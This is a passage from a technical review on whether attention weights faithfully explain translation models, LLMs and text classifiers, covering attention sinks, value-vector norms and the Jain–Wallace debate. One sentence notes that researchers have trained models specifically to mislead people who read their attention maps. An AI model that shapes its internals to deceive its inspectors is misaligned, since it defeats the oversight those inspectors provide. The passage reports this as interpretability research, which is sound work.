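Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, used such heads in a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. They scored every head of Gemma-4 E4B by how often its highest weight fell on the correct source word, using word alignments from another language model, and kept the best eight for each language pair. During translation, the system holds back an output word if these heads attend to a source word beyond what the speaker has already said. With a delay of about two seconds, it reached a BLEU score of 28.76 from English to German, against 22.35 for the organisers' baseline. From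 English to Chinese, it scored 36.01, below the baseline's 40.85.

On average, 81% of this system's attention went to parts of the prompt outside the source sentence, such as the instructions and the translation so far. The system uses only the attention to source words, which averaged 17%. Encoder-decoder models can show a similar imbalance. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026) found that in translation from English into four African languages, ordinary words received only 9% to 17% of the cross-attention, and the end-of-sentence token received most of the rest.

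Some recent word-alignment tools do not use these weights. *TransAlign* (2025) passes the two sentences separately through the encoder of a translation model and links words whose vectors have a high dot product. *OmniAlign* (2026) also compares token vectors, taken from a multilingual language model. Such tools can show that two words have similar representations, but not where a decoder was attending when it produced a word.

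### Matches without reliance and mismatches without error

Human alignments record which words correspond in meaning. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, agreement with these alignments makes an attention map plausible, but the map may still be unfaithful. Chen and colleagues' results are a clear example, because their best links come from weights that the model computes after the target word is already in the prefix. A high weight on "man" at the step where the model takes "homme" as input cannot have led it to produce "homme".

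Such a match is still informative, because a model that attends to "man" after taking in "homme" across many different sentences must have learned some relation between the two words. The equivalent in a query model would be regular attention to "cities" just after the model has written `p:has_city`. That would be evidence that the model has learned the correspondence, but it would not show whether the model used it to produce the predicate.

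Agreement between attention weights and GIZA++ calls for the same caution as agreement with Luz and Finger's dictionary, because GIZA++ infers its word links from sentences and their translations, not from a neural model's internals.

A mismatch is equally hard to interpret, because the model may predict the next word from the target prefix. Li describes an experiment by Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), who disturbed either the source sentence or the target prefix of a transformer, leaving the other unchanged, to estimate how much each contributed to a prediction. The source contributed most when the model was copying a name. In the middle of a set phrase such as "ladies and gentlemen", the prefix contributed more, and the highest attention weight then usually fell on closing punctuation or the end-of-sentence token. AER counts these links as errors, although the model is behaving sensibly.

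Queries contain many tokens of this kind. In the query about the Carew Cross, `where`, `brack_open`, `sep_dot` and `brack_close` have no counterpart in the question, and the model can predict them from the query's fixed form. Any score would depend heavily on how researchers treat these tokens. Koehn and Knowles excluded unlinked output words from their scores, whereas Ghader and Monz treated them as linked equally to every input word, which penalises a model for concentrating its attention on one input word.

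## Why a large weight need not mean a large contribution

The highest weight in a row of a translation model's attention map often falls on the end-of-sentence token or the final full stop, neither of which seems to help much in choosing the next word. That position may contribute almost nothing to the output, because a weight only sets the proportion in which a vector enters a sum. The effect on the output also depends on the vector's content and size, and on what else the decoder adds to the sum. Some of these complications are serious for a claim such as "the model linked 'where' to `dbo_location`", but others hardly arise with short questions.

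### Vectors that mix several words

An attention map may have a column labelled "Where", but the encoder's vector at that position also contains information about other words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in BERT, a 12-layer transformer encoder that Google trained to fill in missing words. For each position $j$ and each input word $i$, they computed how strongly the vector $e_j$ reacts to a tiny change in the word's initial vector $x_i$, and expressed the result as a share of the total over all words:

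$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

The study used 408 text samples averaging 58 tokens. A word's median share at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another word had a larger share at 30% of the positions.

These figures are weaker evidence against attention maps than they seem. With 58 tokens, an equal split would give each token 1.7%, so a word still contributes about six times the average share at its own position. The shares also measure how sensitive a vector is to tiny changes in a word, not how much information the vector holds about that word. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear transformation that recovered the original word from the last layer's vectors for 93% of the tokens.

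So the label "Where" on the column is usually justified, but the decoder may be using other information in the vector. Brunner and colleagues found that most of the mixed-in information came from nearby words, and in a short template question every word is nearby. In "where is Carew Cross located in?", the decoder could put a high weight on "where" to get information about "located". The exact percentages may differ in a translation model, whose encoder learns a different task.

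### Value vectors that are nearly zero

In a transformer, each weight multiplies a value vector, and the layer then multiplies the sum by one more matrix, $W^O$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rearranged these steps so that each input position has a single transformed vector $f(x_j)$:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

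Here $x_j$ is the encoder's vector at position $j$, $W^V$ and $b^V$ are the learned parameters that produce the value vector, and $y_i$ is the output of one attention head. They proposed measuring a position's contribution by the length, or norm, of the vector it adds to the sum, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. If $f(x_j)$ is close to zero, the position contributes almost nothing even with a large weight.

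The following row for the Carew Cross question shows an extreme case, with invented numbers and an end-of-sentence token added to the question:

| Input token | Weight | Transformed vector | Length | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where | 0.20 | (3, 4) | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| is | 0.05 | (0, 2) | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Carew | 0.05 | (−3, 0) | 3.00 | 0.15 |
| Cross | 0.08 | (0, −3) | 3.00 | 0.24 |
| ? | 0.02 | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 0.04 |
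| end of sentence | 0.60 | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The end-of-sentence token has by far the highest weight but contributes the least. "Where" has a third of that weight but contributes over thirty times as much. The head's output is about (0.51, 0.68), and without the end-of-sentence token's contribution it would be (0.49, 0.66).

Kobayashi and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in BERT. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives very high weights to the separator tokens that mark the end of each passage. Changing those weights had little effect on BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia extracts through the model and compared the weights with the lengths of the transformed vectors. For separator tokens, the rank correlation was −0.69, so the vectors tended to be short where the weights were high, which largely cancelled out the high weights.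 The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

In a typical BERT head, vector lengths vary by about 22% around their average, so a very large weight on a content word would rarely mean a negligible contribution. However, common words had systematically shorter vectors than rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and rarity), while the weights showed almost no such relation. A map may therefore overstate the contribution of "is" or "the" compared with that of "monument".

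In a German-to-English transformer, extracting word alignments from these lengths instead of the weights reduced the best layer's error rate from 29.8% to 25.0%. But the lengths don't account for direction. In the table, "is" and "Cross" push the second component of the output in opposite directions, and two long vectors could cancel each other completely.

### What the target prefix adds

A transformer's decoder layer doesn't replace its current vector with the result of cross-attention. It adds the two together, which is known as a residual connection. If $s_t$ is the decoder's vector at step $t$ before cross-attention, the new vector (leaving out a rescaling step) is:

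$$s'_t = s_t + \sum_j \alpha_{tj} f(x_j)$$

The attention map shows only the weights from the second term. The first term contains what the decoder has computed from the target prefix, which may be enough to determine the output.

The encoder's vectors stay the same while the decoder writes the query, so the transformed vectors in the table apply at every step and only the weights change. Suppose the decoder has just written `dbo_location var_x`, and the form of the query requires `sep_dot` next. Let $s_t$ be (6, 1), where the first number is the score for `sep_dot` and the second is the score for `brack_close`. Of the six transformed vectors, the one at "Carew" favours `brack_close` most. Even if it received all the weight, the sum would be (3, 1) and `sep_dot` would still win. Since cross-attention returns a weighted average of these six vectors, no set of weights could change the outcome,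 even though the weights would still add up to 1 and the row would still have a darkest cell.

Real decoders have several layers, and from the second layer onwards $s_t$ also includes source information that entered in earlier layers. A low contribution in one layer therefore does not prove that the source was irrelevant to the token.

### Different weights with the same result

A different set of weights can produce the same output as the six in the table. Lowering the end-of-sentence token's weight to 0.10 and setting "Where" to 0.205, "is" to 0.347 and "Cross" to 0.278, with the other two unchanged, gives exactly the same vector. The darkest cell would then be at "is", but the rest of the model would receive the same vector from the attention head.

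Brunner and colleagues worked out when this is possible. If the transformed vectors are the rows of a matrix $T$ and the weights form a row $a$, the output is $aT$. Another row $a + \tilde{a}$ gives the same output if

$$\tilde{a}T = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_j \tilde{a}_j = 0$$

The second condition keeps the sum of the weights at 1, and a small enough $\tilde{a}$ keeps every weight positive. Such a change generally exists when there are at least two more input positions than components in a value vector. The example meets this requirement, with six positions and two-component vectors. BERT's value vectors have 64 components, so the problem arises only with longer inputs.

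For a question of five or ten words, then, the weights can normally be worked out from the head's output, so this objection has little force. It has even less force against the recurrent model of Bahdanau and colleagues, whose annotations each contain 2,000 numbers. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) argues that the problem is also smaller than it looks for long inputs, because the head must compute any alternative weights from its queries and keys, and the size of the keys limits which weights it can produce. Brunner and colleagues had left this constraint out of their proof. Bhardwaj and colleagues still regarded the weights for long inputs as prone to being non-unique.

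To deal with the ambiguity, Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention. They subtract from the weights $A$ the part that has no influence on the output:

$$A^{\perp} = A - \text{Proj}_{\text{LN}(T)}(A)$$

LN(T), the left null space of $T$, is the set of all changes to the weights that leave the output unchanged. Effective attention is the weights with their component in LN(T) removed. It is no longer a set of proportions, since some of its entries may be negative. On BERT inputs of up to 128 tokens, effective attention removed the peak at separator tokens found in the middle layers of ordinary attention maps. In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) applied it to BERT on several language tasks and also found less emphasis on the separator token. They recommend it over raw attention for studying a transformer's behaviour.

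Effective attention would not help with most questions to a database, however, because in BERT it is identical to the ordinary weights for inputs of up to 64 tokens. A token with a tiny but non-zero value vector therefore keeps its large weight. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure works at any length and would show that such a token contributes little.

### One row for every possible next token

A decoder computes its attention weights before it chooses a token, so the weights are the same for every candidate token. In *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) used this to argue against reading the weights as an alignment.

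Suppose at the sixth step of the Carew Cross query, the model gives `dbo_location` a probability of 0.60 and `dbo_country` 0.35. The model uses the same attention weights to compute both probabilities, so a high weight on "Where" cannot show why `dbo_location` is more probable. Ding and colleagues argue that a good method should depend on the output word being explained. The gradient of a word's probability does, because each candidate word has its own gradient. In their experiments, a gradient-based method gave better alignments than attention weights.

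The argument matters most when the model spreads probability over several tokens. If `dbo_location` has a probability of 0.99, attributing the attention row to that token alone introduces little error. The argument also does not affect claims about the whole step, such as how much the decoder used the question before a token was selected.

### Weights that control how much of the source enters

In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) accept that attention weights in translation models align words badly, and argue that the bad alignments show how the model works.

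They trained a transformer with six layers and four heads per layer on 1.9 million German–English sentence pairs, and compared its attention weights with human alignments of 508 pairs. They then sorted the wrong links in the best layer into five categories. Three are links to the end-of-sentence token or the final full stop: from ordinary words, from words with no direct translation, and from the last pieces of split words. These account for 60.6% of the errors, or 38.7% when each row is assigned to the word just fed in. The other two categories are links from function words to the next content word, and links to other wrong words.

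The end-of-sentence token's value vector had a length close to zero in every head. To check whether this was a coincidence, Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained the model five times from different random starting points. Every model had a closing token with near-zero value vectors. In the fifth model, that token was the full stop instead of the end-of-sentence token, so the role is not tied to one symbol.

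The attention weights must add up to 1, but if most of the weight falls on a vector near zero, cross-attention adds very little to $s_t$. The residual connection still carries $s_t$ forward, so the target prefix dominates the next layer's input and the decoder can ignore the source.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà checked this against their separate estimate of how much the source contributes. They added a little random noise to the source words' initial vectors and recorded how much the probability of the output word $y_t$ varied over $N$ noisy versions:

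$$C_S(y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(P_n(y_t) - \bar{P}(y_t)\right)^2$$

$P_n(y_t)$ is the probability with the $n$-th noisy version and $\bar{P}(y_t)$ is the average. Adding noise to the prefix instead measures the prefix's contribution. At "gentlemen" in "ladies and gentlemen", where the prefix contributes heavily, cross-attention added only a short vector. Gradients showed a similar pattern for other words. The word "by" depended mainly on the preceding "begin", and "for" on "thanking". The model writes the name "Burtone" in three pieces. The first piece depended almost entirely on the source, while the later ones also depended on the pieces before them.

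Across the test set, 49.1% of prepositions and similar words had more than half of their attention on the closing tokens, compared with 12.4% of verbs and 6.8% of numerals. Ferrando and Costa-jussà interpret this as a difference between words that depend on their context and words that depend on the source, and add that function words are more prone to this pattern. The figures fit that interpretation only loosely, because two kinds of function words, determiners (9.4%) and auxiliary verbs (4.5%), have low figures, while nouns are fairly high at 24%.

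Ferrando and Costa-jussà count all this in favour of attention as an interpretability method because a large weight on the end-of-sentence token accurately shows, to a reader who knows what it means, that the decoder takes little from the source at that step. The smaller weights at such steps are also informative. Ignoring the closing tokens and taking the highest remaining weight lowered the alignment error rate from 47.7% to 39.3%, so the model was still attending to relevant source words to some extent.

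The evidence for the mechanism is convincing, particularly the five training runs. The broader conclusion that cross-attention is well suited to explaining translations needs some qualification. A reader has to inspect the value vectors to learn which token is idle, so the weights do not explain the model by themselves. The weights also do not show which earlier output word mattered, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà needed gradients to find that out. They compared the weights with source contributions but did not force the weights to change, which would have tested more directly whether the weights control the flow of information.

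A query model may well behave the same way. The rows for `sep_dot` and `brack_close` would then be dark at the question mark or the end-of-sentence token, which would be sensible. The same pattern in the row for `dbo_location` would be more interesting, because it would suggest that the model was predicting the predicate from the monument's name.

### Tokens that absorb attention in language models

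Decoder-only large language models, which process the question and the query as one sequence, give even more attention to uninformative tokens. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a large weight but contributes little. The sink is usually the first token, often a special marker for the beginning of the text.

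Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured the share of heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that give this marker an average weight above 0.8. It was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. An attention map of a randomly chosen head in the largest model would probably show one dark column and almost nothing else.

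Sinks form largely regardless of the text. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B had a sink at the first token (here with a threshold of 0.3) when the input was ordinary text, and 91% did when it was a random string of tokens. They also trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1, and no sinks appeared. This supports the idea that a sink absorbs a head's surplus weight.

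Barbero and colleagues found a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. The apostrophe has the largest value vector in the head and the first token the smallest, so the head contributes to the output after an apostrophe but adds almost nothing when it attends to the first token.

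In a decoder-only model, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token always has a weight of 1 on itself. This may explain why sinks form at the first position. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself as well. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of heads that used that token as a sink rose from 0.1% to 74%. The same change created sinks in all five models they tested, although the effect was much weaker in Mistral-7B.

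Under this restriction, the first token never receives information from later ones, so its value vectors are identical for every prompt that begins with the same marker. What it adds to a head's output therefore cannot contain anything about the question. Only the amount it adds varies, much as in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's account of the end-of-sentence token.

The sink's contribution may still be far from zero. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the sink's value vector is typically three to ten times shorter than others in the same head. If the average vector has length 1, a sink with 80% of the weight and a vector five times shorter than average would contribute 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and all the other tokens together at most about 0.20. The same paper found that the sink's vector points in an unusual direction. *On the Nature of Attention Sink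 that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that a short vector can still matter, and describes the sink as a shared bias that the model adds to the output at every position. According to *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), only some sinks have vectors large enough to influence the model's internal states significantly. It is therefore necessary to check the value vectors before concluding that a sink contributes little.

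Leaving out the first token does not always remove the problem. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in which tokens far into the text, such as the one at position 1,120, become sinks in the middle layers. Newer architectures may have fewer sinks of any kind. Kiya and colleagues mention Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss as examples designed to reduce them.

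Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether more attention makes a token more influential. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head of several small language models, which raised the average weight on these tokens by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B became no better at using the context, and OPT-1.3B improved at some distances and got worse at others. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter because of what their vectors contain rather than the attention they receive. But the increase in weight was small in absolute terms (from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B), so the lack of consistent improvement is only weak evidence that attention is unimportant.

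In a map of question words against query symbols for such a model, dropping the sink and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 makes the pattern among the question words visible, but it hides how much the head took from the question. If the first token has a weight of 0.98, "where" has 0.015 and the rest share 0.005, the rescaled map shows "where" at 0.75. That would look like strong evidence of a link to `dbo_location`, although the head took almost nothing from the question.

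## The dispute over attention in text classifiers

The debate over attention as explanation began in 2019 with text classifiers, models that assign a label to a text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that very different attention weights often led to almost the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied later that year that this finding does not rule out attention as an explanation.

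A text classifier makes one prediction per text, so it has a single row of attention weights and no target prefix that could determine the output in place of the text. This makes tests on classifiers easier to interpret than tests on a model that writes queries, but their results may not hold for such a model.

### Two requirements for an explanation

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights faithfully explain a prediction. They reasoned that faithful weights should correlate with other measures of each word's importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter call these requirements consistency and exclusivity.

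Jain and Wallace's main model encodes the text with a bidirectional LSTM, then applies additive attention like that of Bahdanau and colleagues. Dot-product attention gave similar results. For comparison, they trained models with an averaging encoder, which processes each word separately, so the vector at "waste" contains no information about the words around it.

In seven of Jain and Wallace's datasets, the model chooses between two labels. The texts include film reviews (SST and IMDB), tweets about drug reactions, posts about hockey or baseball, news articles (AG News) and hospital discharge summaries (Diabetes and Anemia). In the other tasks, the model answers questions about a text or decides whether one sentence follows from another. Average lengths range from 8 to 2,188 words. They left translation for future work and said that interpretability is more often a concern in classification.

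### Correlation with gradients and erasure

To compare attention with gradients and erasure, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by each measure and calculated Kendall's τ. This statistic looks at every pair of words and checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed while computing the gradients, so a word's score excludes any effect the word has on the output by changing those weights.

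They averaged τ over the texts in each class. The table gives the lowest and highest of these averages.

| Attention compared with | Encoder | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Recurrent | 0.08 (hockey or baseball) | 0.47 (Diabetes) |
| Gradients | Averaging | 0.48 (questions about CNN articles) | 0.84 (a reasoning task) |
| Erasure | Recurrent | 0.05 (hockey or baseball) | 0.44 (several datasets) |

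The correlations are weak for the recurrent encoder and much higher for the averaging encoder. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because the recurrent encoder's vectors mix information from different words.

τ can also be low because the rankings differ on words that hardly matter. Suppose attention ranks the words of "a complete waste of time" in the order "waste", "complete", "time", "of", "a", while gradients give "waste", "complete", "a", "of", "time". The top two words are the same, but three of the ten pairs are in opposite order, so τ is only (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4, which is about the average for SST.

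Jain and Wallace acknowledged this problem but replied that such noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and erasure. On every dataset except SNLI, which consists of sentence pairs, that correlation was on average more than 0.2 higher than the correlation between attention and erasure. Their reply is reasonable, but they could not rule out that attention agrees well with the other measures on the few most important words.

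### Shuffled and adversarial weights

To test the other requirement, Jain and Wallace used counterfactual weights. They kept the encoder's vectors unchanged, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times and recorded how much the prediction changed. They measured the change by total variation distance (TVD), where $\hat{y}_{1i}$ and $\hat{y}_{2i}$ are the probabilities of label $i$ before and after:

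$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$$

With two labels, the total variation distance (TVD) is the size of the change in either label's probability. If the probability of "positive" rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the TVD is 0.01.

One of Jain and Wallace's examples is a hostile film review that includes the phrase "what a waste of time". The model put a high weight on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed this probability by a median of only 0.006. In all the datasets, they found many texts where one word had a large weight but shuffling made little difference. The clearest exception was the records of patients with diabetes, where shuffling often changed the prediction a lot. They suggest that a few words in these records are very strong evidence, so the model needs to attend to them.

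They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights but leave the prediction nearly the same. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \alpha') = \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}[\alpha \,\|\, m] + \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}[\alpha' \,\|\, m], \qquad m = \frac{\alpha + \alpha'}{2}$$

Here $\text{KL}[p \,\|\, q]$ is the sum of $p_j \log(p_j / q_j)$ over all words. The JSD is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when they fall on entirely different words. For a text of two words, swapping weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives a JSD of 0.19.

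The search maximised the JSD from the original attention weights while keeping the TVD between predictions below 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. It often found weights with a JSD close to the maximum of 0.69. For the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction remained 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

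The design of the classifier helps to explain why the search succeeded so often. In the two-label tasks, the final layer multiplies the weighted sum of annotations by a parameter vector $\theta$ and applies a sigmoid function $\sigma$, which turns any number into a probability:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

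Each position therefore has a single score $s_t$, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of these scores. Suppose the recurrent encoder has spread information about the negative sentiment across the whole review, and every position has a score between −4.6 and −4.4. Any attention weights then give a probability between 0.010 and 0.012. With an averaging encoder, "waste" might instead have a score of −9 and all the other words 0. A weight of 0.51 on "waste" would give a probability of about 0.01, but moving that weight to "was" would raise the probability to 0.5.

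If every position contains the information needed for the prediction, a dark cell at "waste" correctly shows which position received the most attention. But attending to any other position would have produced the same prediction.

### Removing words until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently ran a related test. They set some of the attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted a review's rating, with five or ten possible labels. One type of model attended to single words. The other combined words into sentences and then attended to the sentences. For this type, Serrano and Smith changed only the weights on sentences.

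Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random item. In the few exceptions, the two weights were usually close. However, the effect was often tiny even when the weights differed by 0.4. In recurrent models that attend to sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision for about 9% of the topic questions and 14% of the IMDB reviews.

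These low percentages do not necessarily count against attention. If three sentences each identify a question as about sport, removing any one of them will not change the label. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one at a time, in order of weight, until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random ranking and a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight.

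Attention usually did better than chance but worse than gradients. In all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking was the first to change the decision in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking. Gradients have an advantage in this test because they estimate how changing a weight affects the decision, and the test changes those weights. The comparison still shows that removing words in order of attention often removes more than necessary to change the decision.

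The encoder again made a large difference. Models with recurrent encoders often kept their decision until a large share of the weights had been removed. Models that only combined neighbouring words changed their decision much sooner. In models without an encoder, ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by gradient, or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results for the averaging encoder.

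Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. They also warned that their test would be too coarse for translation, where almost any change might alter the chosen word.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing. They objected to the conclusions Jain and Wallace drew from shuffled and adversarial weights, and to the lack of controls.

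| Jain and Wallace's approach | Objection | Wiegreffe and Pinter's test |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the weights in a trained model and leave everything else unchanged | The model learned its weights and its other parameters together, so the weights are not free-standing parts | Train a whole model to have different weights |
| Treat other weights with the same prediction as a rival explanation | An explanation need not be the only one | None, because the objection concerns the definition of an explanation |
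| Use each dataset as a test of attention | Some tasks do not need attention | Give every word the same weight |
| Report how far adversarial weights are from the original ones | Weights may also vary between ordinary training runs | Train the same model from different random starting points |

The objection about free-standing parts has some merit. The adversarial search chose new weights for each text separately, and nothing guarantees that the model's own attention layer could produce them. Jain and Wallace conceded that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce such weights. The experiment still shows that the rest of the classifier gives nearly the same prediction with very different weights, though it doesn't show that a similarly trained model would ever have them.

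Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention may provide *an* explanation even if it isn't the only one. If a film review contains both "brilliant" and "moving", either word might be enough for a positive label, and highlighting only one would be incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace had considered this and thought that a model should then highlight all the plausible explanations. The argument is harder to apply to Jain and Wallace's own example, because "was" is not another reason for disliking a film. A defender of attention would have to say that the vector at "was" contained information about "waste", in which case the word under the dark cell is misleading.

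Wiegreffe and Pinter also conceded that a strict definition of faithfulness can sensibly require an explanation to be exclusive. On that definition, if a model can produce very different attention weights for the same prediction, the weights alone do not show how it gets from input to output. They argued that an explanation meant only to be plausible need not be the only one.

They added that adversarial weights are easy to find when a model reduces a long text to a single number. The average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the search can adjust 179 weights and only has to keep one probability the same. The most open-ended task, answering questions about CNN articles, was much harder to manipulate. A query model that chooses among about 2,200 tokens may also be harder to manipulate than a classifier with two labels.

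### Tasks that do not need attention

To find out which tasks need attention, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same recurrent model with equal weights on all words. The table gives F1 scores.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |

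Learning the weights brought almost no benefit on the last three datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped AG News and the sports dataset from their later experiments and kept SST as a borderline case.

This weakens some of Jain and Wallace's evidence. Their lowest correlations came from the sports dataset, where the weights hardly matter, and shuffling the weights had the clearest effect on predictions for patients with diabetes, in the task that benefits most from attention. But an attention map looks much the same whether or not the task needs attention, so anyone who wants to use a map as an explanation would first have to train the model with equal weights. Few people who publish maps do this.

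Wiegreffe and Pinter also compared eight models trained from different random starting points. On SST, the models' attention weights were surprisingly similar. On Diabetes, the weights for patients without the disease varied so much between ordinary training runs that the adversarial weights for this group look less remarkable.

Because of that variation, an attention map from a single model is poor evidence about the task in general. The same caution applies to Luz and Finger's dictionary, which came from one trained model. The variation does not make any one model's weights unfaithful, since two models may really use different words to reach the same label.

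### A trained adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter then looked for a complete model that makes the same predictions with different weights. They trained an adversary $a$ to imitate the predictions of the original model $b$ while moving its attention away from the original weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}[\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b]$$

Training minimises this quantity, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly training rewards weights that differ from the original. The adversary has to use one set of parameters for all texts, unlike the adversarial search, which can choose any weights for each text. The next table shows the most accurate adversaries whose weights differ from the original by an average JSD of at least 0.4.

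| Dataset | F1, original | F1, adversary | Change in prediction (TVD) | Difference in weights (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

The results from these models address the objection about free-standing parts and partly support Jain and Wallace, because a whole model can learn quite different weights without losing accuracy. On IMDB, the JSD could rise to 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905. The weights were harder to change on Diabetes, where the F1 score fell to 0.690 when the JSD reached 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that most of their curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but thought that searching separately for each text considerably exaggerates how easy it is.

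The new models also needed a training incentive to produce very different attention weights. When $\lambda$ was zero, training rewarded only similar predictions, and the average JSD was between 0.04 and 0.10. Other researchers later trained models specifically to mislead people who read their attention maps.

### Attention weights as a guide for a simpler model

In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the original weights contain useful information that the adversary's weights lack. They built a simple classifier that processes each word separately, like Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, and fixed its attention weights in advance for every text, in both training and testing. If the weights fall on words that help predict the label, this classifier should do well.

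| Weights in the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights were better on every dataset than both equal weights and the weights the simple classifier learned itself, so they are clearly not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much worse than the original model's on three of the four datasets, and worse than equal weights on SST and IMDB.

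Anemia is the exception, where the adversary's weights scored 0.932 and the original ones 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a few informative words in these records are hard to replace, so this adversary stayed closer to the original weights. However, its average JSD was about 0.58, compared with about 0.62 on SST and IMDB, and that gap seems small to explain such a different result.

The Diabetes figures also call for some caution. With the $\lambda$ of 0.001 used in this test, the adversary's own F1 score had already dropped to 0.690, so it was not an equally good model with different weights. IMDB gives a fairer comparison because the adversary itself scored 0.905 there, but the simple classifier scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights.

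Even this result has more than one explanation. A recurrent adversary can pass information about "waste" to the position of "was" and then attend to "was". Its weights would correctly show where it read from, but they would be useless to a classifier that sees only the word "was" at that position. Attention weights can therefore be faithful to the model that produced them even when they don't help another model.

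Attention weights that work well as a guide show that the original model attends to positions where the word itself is informative, but not that its predictions depended on those words. Luz and Finger's dictionary passed a similar test when it helped new models.

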